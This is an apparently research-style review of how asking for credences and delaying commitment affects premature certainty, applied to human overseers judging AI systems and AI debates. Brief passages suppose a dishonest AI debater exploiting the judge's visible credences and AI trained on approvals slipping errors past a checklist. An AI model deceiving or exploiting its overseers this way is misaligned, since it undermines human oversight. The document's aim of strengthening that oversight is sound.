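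Asking people to fill in a distribution, with a box for the probability of each range of outcomes, may only change what they write down. Someone who is certain that a team will score between 19 and 30 points may still put 2% in each of the other boxes because the boxes are there. Hu and Simmons (2023) removed this problem in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants made a best guess, filled in a distribution or didn't, and then said how likely their guess was to be close. In ten preregistered studies, filling in the distribution sometimes made no difference but usually made people more confident.

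One of these studies asked 583 American football fans to predict how many points a team would score. Their guesses were within five points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at about 60%. Fans who had filled in a distribution were about four percentage points more confident than fans who had gone straight to the confidence question. In another study, with 1,816 people, confidence rose by about the same amount whether people filled in the distribution before or after guessing, and their guesses got no better. Hu and Simmons had expected the exercise to lower confidence, but none of the three ways they tried to make it do so worked.

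Hu and Simmons also found, in most of the studies where they checked, that distributions implied wider ranges than people gave directly. The same exercise can therefore make people look more cautious by one measure while making them surer of their best guess. The four-point increase in confidence is small next to overconfidence of more than 20 points, but anyone hoping to prevent premature certainty would want a decrease. Hu and Simmons think that dividing up the probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They could not reproduce the lasting effect on later ranges.

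In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues report that people are still overconfident when they give their judgments as probability distributions. They argue that people know there is much they don't know, but don't know how widely to spread their probabilities to account for it.

Haran and colleagues note that they did not test their method on discrete events, such as which candidate will win an election. Most oversight questions are of this kind. An overseer considering four competing explanations of why a program fails might feel obliged to assign some probability to each, which would lower her stated confidence in her favourite without making her more willing to abandon it.

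People can give a narrow range without being certain. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people giving ranges are trying to be informative as well as right. "Between 1 million and 1 billion" is a safe answer to a question about the population of the United Kingdom, but useless. If they are right, an organisation shouldn't infer how sure an overseer is from the width of her range.

In the four-step method, used in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the true value lies between the limits. The older three-step method fixes the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%, and experts give limits that match it.

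Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried the four steps on 79 specialists, who estimated rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident by 12 points (margin of error 3.5 to 20). In the two of the three studies that also compared the methods, the four-step method reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations more, but the true advantage could be close to zero or nearly twice that. The method takes little effort to try with overseers who estimate quantities, but for a yes-or-no question it adds nothing to asking for a single credence.

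### Rewarding honest credences

A scoring rule gives a person a reason to report what she believes, but it can't make the belief more accurate. A judge who is 99% confident when the evidence warrants 88% will still report 99%, because under the log score she expects to lose 0.13 points by reporting 88%.

A scoring rule can discourage a judge from knowingly exaggerating, such as by entering 99% just to finish. If she believes 88%, entering 99% loses her an average of 0.012 points under the Brier score and 0.28 under the log score. The two scores use different scales, but each loss can be compared with what she gains by honestly reporting 88% instead of 50%. Exaggerating loses 8% of that gain under the Brier score and 60% under the log score. The log score therefore deters this kind of exaggeration better, provided that the judge understands it and cares about her points.

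However, understanding the rule can backfire. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a popular way of paying for credences, in which a participant's chance of winning a prize equals one minus her Brier score. Students in Pittsburgh learned the probability that a hidden urn was red rather than blue, and only had to report it back. If the probability was 80%, their chances of winning $8 were as follows:

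| Report | If the urn is red | If it is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honest reporting gives the highest overall chance of winning. Reporting 70% instead lowers that chance by only one percentage point, worth eight cents, and raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%.

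Among students who saw their chances of winning for each colour on screen, 41.5% of reports differed from the probability they had been told. Among students told only that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% did. The extra false reports were mostly shifts towards 50%, and some students explained that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize. A third group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, and 32.5% of their reports were still false. Of the 60 students who received no figures, one asked to see them afterwards.

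The students also updated their reports after each of two draws from the urn, which is closer to what a debate judge does. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, students who could see the payoffs reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students who could not.

Distortions like these can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the payoff figures, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why they competed more often, as in the original experiment. The measured gap in confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures.

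Other work supports this conclusion. The *Replication Report* on the experiment, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, confirmed the pull towards 50%, but it reanalysed the original data rather than recruiting new participants, so it is weaker support than a new experiment would be. The three economists' own review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. A blog post, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, summarises an online comparison in which asking people without paying them for accuracy worked at least as well as the elaborate methods.

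A pull towards 50% can correct an overconfident judge's reports without making her any less certain. A judge who is privately 99% sure but reports 89% to protect herself is as likely as before to ignore the next speech or end the session. If such judges are right 88% of the time, they will pass a calibration test, and their premature certainty will be harder to detect.

The New York judges could also see their possible scores, but this doesn't seem to have pulled their reports toward the middle, since many sessions ended at exactly 99%. The comparison with Pittsburgh is loose, because the New York judges were not playing for money and faced a log score, and nobody tested whether they would have reported differently without seeing the scores. The Pittsburgh results are a reason to tell new overseers that honest reports score best, and to show the payoff table only to those who ask.

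The New York rule also scored only the credence at the end of a session, so a judge lost nothing by entering a careless or insincere number in the middle. Danz and colleagues paid for only one of the three guesses in a round, so students had to take all three seriously. If a debate has a fixed number of rounds, researchers could do the same by scoring one round picked at random.

### Whether stating a view keeps a mind open

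Asking a judge how confident she is while evidence is still coming in seems a natural way to keep her from settling too soon, because each request reminds her that the matter is still open. This assumes that she can report a belief without changing it. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, by Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues, compares two accounts of what happens when someone is asked what they believe. On the classical (Markov) account, a person watching a murder mystery has a definite degree of belief in each suspect's guilt at every moment, and reports it when asked. On the quantum account, she has no definite belief until the question makes her form one, and answering partly shapes what she thinks next.

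Interim answers also play a role in Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992). *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) describes the model's two modes. In the step-by-step mode, a person revises her belief after each piece of evidence and reports it. In the end-of-sequence mode, she revises it once, after taking in all the evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn's review of earlier experiments found that step-by-step answers can give too much influence to the latest evidence, while a single answer at the end can give too much to the earliest.

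A simplified version shows how the order matters. Suppose each speech for answer A moves a judge halfway from her current credence to 100%, and each speech against A moves her halfway to 0%. If she starts at 50% and hears the speech for A first, she goes to 75% and then to 37.5%. In the opposite order, she goes to 25% and then to 62.5%. A rational judge who gives the two speeches equal weight would end at 50% either way.

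If debate judges behave like this, asking them for a judgment after every speech would make early certainty less likely to last, but would give an advantage to whoever speaks last. The New York researchers mostly avoided this problem by showing judges both speeches in a round before asking for a credence.

*Zeno's paradox in decision making* (Yearsley and Pothos, 2016) reports a less welcome effect. In an experiment run twice, with 450 and 581 people, participants read that a man called Smith was accused of poisoning his flatmate. Nearly everyone began by judging him innocent, and the researchers analysed only those who did. Participants then read 12 weak pieces of evidence for his guilt, such as a previous conviction for assault. One group gave a verdict only at the end, while the others also gave verdicts after every one, two, three, four or six pieces.

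Being asked for a judgment makes no difference to what a rational person believes. If anything, people who answer more often should be less likely to say "innocent" every time, because they have more chances to give the wrong answer by mistake. The researchers estimated that about 3% of answers did not match what the person believed. At that rate, someone who never doubted Smith's innocence would have only a 69% chance of answering "innocent" all 12 times.

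Yet *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* (Yearsley and Pothos, 2016) reports that people who gave a few interim verdicts were more likely to call Smith innocent throughout than people who gave only a final verdict. The share fell back somewhat among those who gave the most verdicts, as one would expect if each extra verdict was another chance to answer by mistake. Everyone who said "innocent" throughout also said it at the end, so the interim questions must have left more people holding their original verdict after they had seen all the evidence.

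Yearsley and Pothos had predicted this from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics (it makes no claim that the brain is a quantum device). Each answer resets the person's state of mind to fit the answer, so that the evidence has to start again. If a person gives N verdicts, including the last, and γ is the strength of all the evidence together, the simplest version predicts that the share who say "innocent" every time is

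cos²ᴺ(γ/N).

Suppose 40% would still say "innocent" if asked only at the end. The formula gives 67% with one interim verdict and 82% with three. The researchers used a version that allows for slips and for evidence of unequal strength, and it fitted their data far better than a Bayesian model in which giving a verdict has no effect on later judgments.

The quantum account isn't the only possible explanation. After every verdict, participants had to write a justification, and then a screen reminded them of their answer. Someone who has twice explained in writing why Smith is innocent may keep that verdict to be consistent, or because she now remembers those reasons best. Yearsley and Pothos consider an explanation from memory and set it aside as contrived, but they did not test a group that gave verdicts without justifying them. Overseers who have to write a rationale for each interim judgment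 would be in much the same position.

The experiment asked for verdicts, though, which a person can only repeat or reverse. If she gives a credence instead, she can go from 90% to 70% confidence in Smith's innocence without contradicting herself. Asking for credences might therefore slow revision less, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not test it.

Lee White and his colleagues found a different effect when the questions were about separate things. In earlier experiments, they showed people pairs of images, such as an appealing smartphone advertisement followed by an unappealing one. People who rated the first image rated the second more extremely in the opposite direction than people who had only looked at the first. Their 2020 paper reported the same kind of contrast in opinion surveys of 868 people at 84 organisations. An overseer who scores one AI output before reading the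 next might exaggerate the difference between them, which would widen the score gap that a reward model learns.

These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. White and colleagues' images were unrelated to each other, while all the evidence about Smith bore on a single question and pointed the same way. Evidence in a debate also bears on a single question, but it conflicts. Hogarth and Einhorn made their model for that case, but nobody has checked its predictions on people judging AI systems.

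People form favourites even when nobody asks for a judgment, so leaving out interim questions wouldn't guarantee an open mind. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice*, calls the resulting distortion of later information ubiquitous. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to expect that interim questions prevent premature certainty, and some reason to fear that asking for repeated verdicts with written reasons prolongs it.

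### Measuring early certainty without disturbing it

Researchers still need interim credences to find out when a judge became sure, but asking for them could cause the errors they are trying to detect. Repeated questions might slow revision, so that judges move too little and appear on the movement test to have locked in on their own. The questions might also give the latest speech too much influence, in which case the same test would make judges appear to have overread the evidence.

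A simple check is to ask half the judges for a credence after every round and the other half only at the end, then compare the two groups' final credences and accuracy. If final credences vary by about 25 points from one judge to another, detecting a 10-point difference between the groups takes roughly 100 sessions in each, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 400. The New York experiment had too few human debates for either comparison, and no group of judges who gave a credence only at the end. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues had no group that skipped the middle credence, so it can't show whether giving that credence contributed to people's growing confidence in wrong answers.

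In another design, each judge gives only one interim credence, after a randomly chosen round, and the debate then continues to its end. Judges who report 96% after the first round can then be compared with the answer key, and no earlier question has influenced their answers. Yearsley and Pothos did something similar when they used the first verdict from each of their groups to trace how opinion changed without interruption. This design would be enough to measure overconfidence round by round, but it wouldn't allow the movement test, which needs several credences from the same person.

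Asking judges a question also makes them pause, and the extra time to think may affect their judgment too. *Hilbert space multidimensional modelling of continuous measurements* describes experiments on moving dots in which Busemeyer's group dealt with this by having some participants choose a direction while others, at the same moment, made a response fixed in advance. In a debate trial, a comparison group of judges could copy out a word after each round instead of giving a credence.

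### Private and visible credences

The debaters in the New York experiment could see the judge's credences and her comments on what each side still had to prove. With this feedback, a debater who is losing can present her best evidence before the judge leaves, and she can move on from a point once she has won it.

But a judge can also use the number she reports to influence the people who see it. One New York judge seems to have reported 99% as a threat. Scoring a random round would penalize this. A judge whose true credence is 50% but who reports 99% expects a log score of −3.3 for that round, compared with −1 for an honest report. The researchers could also remove the temptation by keeping the credence private and letting the judge press the debaters through her comments.

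A judge might also be more reluctant to change her mind if others can see her credences, since people may defend a position more firmly once others know it. The Arizona jury experiment gives little support to this worry, because jurors allowed to discuss the case changed their minds as often as those who were not.

Another drawback is that AI debaters that see the judge's credence after every speech can learn during the session what moves her, and a dishonest debater can use this as well as an honest one. Hiding the interim credences would keep that information from both, although training would still reward whatever raised the final credence. No published experiment with human judges of AI arguments appears to have compared private credences with visible ones. Such an experiment would need little new equipment, because the New York software already collected the credences and would only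 have to stop displaying them to the debaters.

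## Trials of procedures that delay commitment

Without changing the question it asks an overseer, an organisation can require her to do something before she answers, such as write down the case against her own view or hear another round of debate. Doctors, intelligence agencies and forensic laboratories use procedures like these, and researchers have tested several of them on professionals and students. Any of them can lead someone to abandon a correct first judgment. A fair trial therefore has to count the correct judgments people abandon as well as the mistakes they correct, but few trials report both.

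### Considering the opposite

In the simplest procedure, a person imagines that the evidence had pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that people misjudge evidence because they don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 people, one on evaluating new evidence about a social issue and one on testing impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

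An overseer who reads that an AI system has passed its safety tests could ask herself whether she would have trusted the same tests if the system had failed them. If not, she is probably accepting them too easily.

Considering the opposite also works on experts. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) gave experts a figure to consider before they made their own estimates. Such a figure normally pulls estimates towards it, but the pull was weaker when the experts listed reasons why the figure was wrong. In a second study, the effects of the figure and of considering the opposite added together, which suggests that listing objections pushes an estimate in one direction whether or not the estimate needs correcting.

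An AI system can also supply the opposing case. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. These participants multiplied their odds on the model's answer by 2.9 on average, close to the factor of 3 that its accuracy justified. The other half multiplied theirs by 5.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, they were right only four percentage points more often than the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If accuracy did not change on the questions the model got right, it rose by about 16 points on the ones the model got wrong. But people who read both arguments had worse Brier scores, probably because their extra doubt worsened their scores on the three-quarters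 of questions the model got right.

The value of this procedure therefore depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If the system is wrong on 5% of questions, a 16-point gain on those would raise overall accuracy by 0.8 points, and a one-point loss on the other 95% would cancel it.

### Structured reflection in diagnosis

Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their collaborators have developed a longer procedure for doctors. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe these steps:

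1. Read the case and write down a diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were correct, but are missing.
5. Name another possible diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for any others.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The fourth step would suit a debate judge. If debater A's answer is right, the story probably contains a passage that shows it, so A's failure to quote one after two rounds is evidence against that answer.

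In one experiment, reflection improved the diagnostic accuracy of residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) by more than 35% on complex cases and made no difference on simple ones. It helped medical students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse than when they gave the first diagnosis that came to mind. Mamede and Schmidt suggest that reflection helps people use what they already know, so it can't help people who lack the knowledge to solve a case and may even mislead them.

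Reflection can also correct an error that researchers have induced. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents diagnosed four cases that resembled ones they had just seen but had different causes. Second-year residents' scores rose from 1.55 out of 4 on first impressions to 2.03 after reflection, and first-year residents' scores rose from 2.03 to 2.31. No group simply looked at the cases again, so the gain might have come from the second look rather than the reflection procedure. Mamede and Schmidt cite a later experiment in which going through a case a second time helped as much as the full procedure.

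Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, pooled trials of guided reflection published up to 2016 and found a modest benefit (effect size 0.38, margin of error 0.23 to 0.52). But much of the research comes from the group that developed the method. When Ilgen and colleagues tested a version on almost 400 clinicians, they found no benefit. Mamede and Schmidt reply that those clinicians had to name three diagnoses before weighing the evidence, which left them little room to draw new ones from it.

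Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, also found no benefit. They gave 186 students four written cases. One group gave only a first impression, while the others followed the reflection steps and had to name two or six alternatives.

| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the student's list |
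|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Students who reflected changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, from wrong to right in 30 and from right to wrong in 40. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection did harm, but it gives no sign that reflection helped. The students often wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another. Students who had to name six alternatives named only three on average.

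Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, also found that reflection did not make students less confident, although it improved their accuracy. They gave 61 Brazilian students 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. One group then spent three and a half minutes reflecting on each photograph, while the other did a word puzzle. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.7% in the first group and fell from 40.5% to 38.4% in the second. Compared with the puzzle, reflection added one correct diagnosis for every 17 photographs, which took about an hour of reflection.

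On the six hardest photographs, students who had reflected were right 23% of the time, but their average confidence was 59% of the maximum. They were as overconfident as the students who had done the puzzle. Structured reflection therefore looks less effective against premature certainty than against wrong diagnoses.

In reflection, people first state a view, which the experiment on Smith's guilt suggested can make them slower to revise it. But those participants had to justify their verdicts, whereas people using reflection must also look for evidence against their diagnosis. Mamede and Schmidt report that telling people to be careful before they had a diagnosis in mind did not help and sometimes made them less accurate. People may need a definite first idea before they can look for its faults.

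### Checklists and time-outs

A checklist can supply alternatives that a person wouldn't think of on her own. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students had to write down every diagnosis they considered. Others did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only half of the patients. The researchers had warned them that the right diagnosis might be missing.

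| Condition | Accuracy | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

The list greatly improved accuracy when it included the right diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than with no procedure, though the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a list improves overall accuracy if it includes the right diagnosis for at least one patient in five.

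The effect on confidence is more worrying, because students with a list were more confident whether or not it included the right diagnosis. The estimated gap was about ten points after adjusting for other differences. Someone who has considered and rejected several alternatives may feel she has been thorough even if the right answer was not among them.

A checklist of common programming errors would probably help an overseer find those errors in AI-written code. But if developers train the AI on her approvals, the mistakes that remain will increasingly be ones missing from her list, and she might approve faulty code with more confidence than she would without the list.

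Results elsewhere are mixed. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019) reviews four studies of checklists. Three reached favourable conclusions and one found no difference from usual care. *Diagnostic Errors* (2022) found that trainee surgeons did not benefit significantly from checklists, or from having 30 minutes instead of 15 for a set of cases. But the trainees with more time used only 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 for the others, so the extra time was a weak test of slowing down. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) uses the term diagnostic "time-out" to mean reflective practice, so the evidence for time-outs is the same as the evidence for reflection.

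An AI system can also write the checklist for its own work. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, GPT-4's research suggestions did not make participants more accurate, although experts thought that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one suggestion was likely to point a novice in the right direction.

A compulsory check is also of little use if the overseer can't carry it out. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians 20 cases, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the physicians also had to say whether the list included the correct diagnosis, which it did in half the cases. They answered this correctly 61.5% of the time, not far above guessing. Their own diagnoses were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for physicians who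 did not have to answer the question. The groups were too small to show that answering it made diagnoses less accurate.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, and marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. She then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. American and British government handbooks recommend the procedure.

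Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses with untrained analysts from the same cohort on a task that required them to state probabilities. Those who used the method were marginally less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with each other. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the 50 analysts in this experiment had used the information and found that those using the method were less likely to consider how common each possibility was to begin with. In a separate experiment in 2019, Whitesmith found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

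Ignoring the starting odds could be a serious fault in AI oversight. Suppose 90% of alerts about an AI system are false alarms, so the odds of a false alarm start at 9 to 1. An overseer then finds two pieces of evidence against a false alarm and one against misbehaviour, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Misbehaviour scores better on the grid because it has less evidence against it, but the odds of a false alarm are still 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. The grid also encourages people to treat each piece of evidence as separate, so a debater who made the same point four times could fill four rows.

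### Recording a judgment before seeing what could bias it

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake. Partly in response, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, according to *Biased and Biasing* (2025).

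Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records what she sees and how confident she is before she looks at the suspect's print. She may revise her first analysis afterward, but the procedure limits how she can do so.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after being told, falsely, that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. This is good evidence that irrelevant information can sway examiners, but it doesn't show how well sequential unmasking prevents that.

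In this procedure, the overseer makes a judgment early and receives some information later, unlike in reflection. She could record her credence before she sees the AI system's verdict, an automated filter's score or a colleague's opinion. The main risk is that she may cling to her own view when the advice is better. An organisation could reduce that risk by letting her revise freely and keeping both credences, which would also show whether her revisions usually help.

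Debate is harder to arrange this way, because almost everything the judge sees comes from someone trying to persuade her. *Biased and Biasing* recommends starting with the more objective evidence, such as camera footage before eyewitness testimony. A debate judge could read the verified quotations and give a credence before she reads the arguments. The New York software already displayed the quotations in a separate panel. This would keep the debaters' rhetoric from influencing her first credence, but the selection of evidence could still bias it, because the debaters would have chosen the quotations.

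### Requiring one more round of debate

Michael and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a rule requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the first round and after any switch of sides. The rule would have applied to eight of the 24 human debates that judges got wrong: six that ended after one round and two that ended just after a switch. Correcting all eight would have raised accuracy from 84% to 90%, but the rule would probably have corrected fewer.

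The rule would add little time. At most about 46 of the 154 human debates ended after one round, so one more round for each would have raised the average of 2.7 rounds by at most 0.3. Debates that ended on a switch would have added slightly more.

The rule's effect on accuracy depends on how many of the early verdicts were right. If it corrected two of the six mistaken early verdicts, it would improve accuracy only if it overturned no more than one correct verdict. That limit is one in 40 correct verdicts if 46 debates ended after one round, and one in 15 if only 21 did.

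The disappointing trials of reflection are only a rough guide to this rule, because students who reflect on a written case get no new information. A judge who stays for a second round sees the debaters answer each other for the first time. But the AI judges in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues did no worse without rebuttals. A guaranteed second round might matter more in training, where it would discourage misleading opening arguments.

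Michael and colleagues also suggested rewarding judges more for being right. That would be less reliable than a compulsory round, because a judge who is wrongly certain expects to gain so little by continuing that only a large change in the incentives would make her stay. A compulsory round keeps her in the debate, though it can't make her read carefully. The rule about switching sides would also need a limit, or a judge who kept changing her mind could never finish.

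Showing arguments for both answers has better evidence, since Recchia and colleagues at least tried it, but it addresses a different problem. It suits an overseer who would otherwise hear from only one AI system and defer to it. A debate judge already hears both sides, but she misses their replies if she leaves early.

Researchers could test the extra round by asking judges for a verdict when they want to stop, having them hear one more round, and then asking again. They would count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If corrections were twice as common as reversals, they would need about 70 changed verdicts to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. Measuring changes in credence would give an answer sooner, and would also show whether the extra round made judges less certain when they were wrong.

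### When delay does harm and which cases merit it

If a is the share of first judgments that are right, delay improves accuracy when

(1 − a) × (share of wrong judgments corrected) > a × (share of right judgments abandoned).

In the experiment by Lambe and colleagues, students corrected roughly 14% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned about 21% of their right ones. At those rates, reflection would help only people whose first judgments were right less than 40% of the time. When verdicts are right 88% of the time, as the New York judges' most confident ones were, another round of reflection would improve accuracy only if it were more than seven times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one.

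That is a demanding standard, but a good judge could meet it. If she weighs new evidence correctly, hearing more of it can't make her less accurate on average, and someone who is 96% sure for good reason will seldom change sides. The risk is that judges will misread the new evidence or take the request to reconsider as a hint that they were wrong. The less experienced physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis of heart disease show that changing one's mind isn't always a sign of good judgment. An organisation can at least avoid giving hints by applying the rule automatically, whichever answer the judge favours.

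Judging by Mamede and Schmidt's results, extra time helps most with cases that an overseer finds difficult but is able to solve. An overseer who can't follow a proof probably needs an expert or new evidence more than extra time. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes doctors Steven Pauker and John Wong, who wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical".

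Overseers can't reliably select these cases by how unsure they feel. Students in the Berlin experiment who followed no procedure were only about 11 points more confident when right than when wrong, and a judge who is certain too early will not ask for more time. Better triggers are events that others can observe, such as a verdict after one round, a switch just before the end, or a disagreement between two overseers. Decisions that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse, such as approving an AI system for release, also merit a second look even when the overseer is sure. Routine outputs usually don't, but an organisation could delay the verdict on a random sample of them to find out how often its overseers' quick judgments change and whether the changes are improvements.
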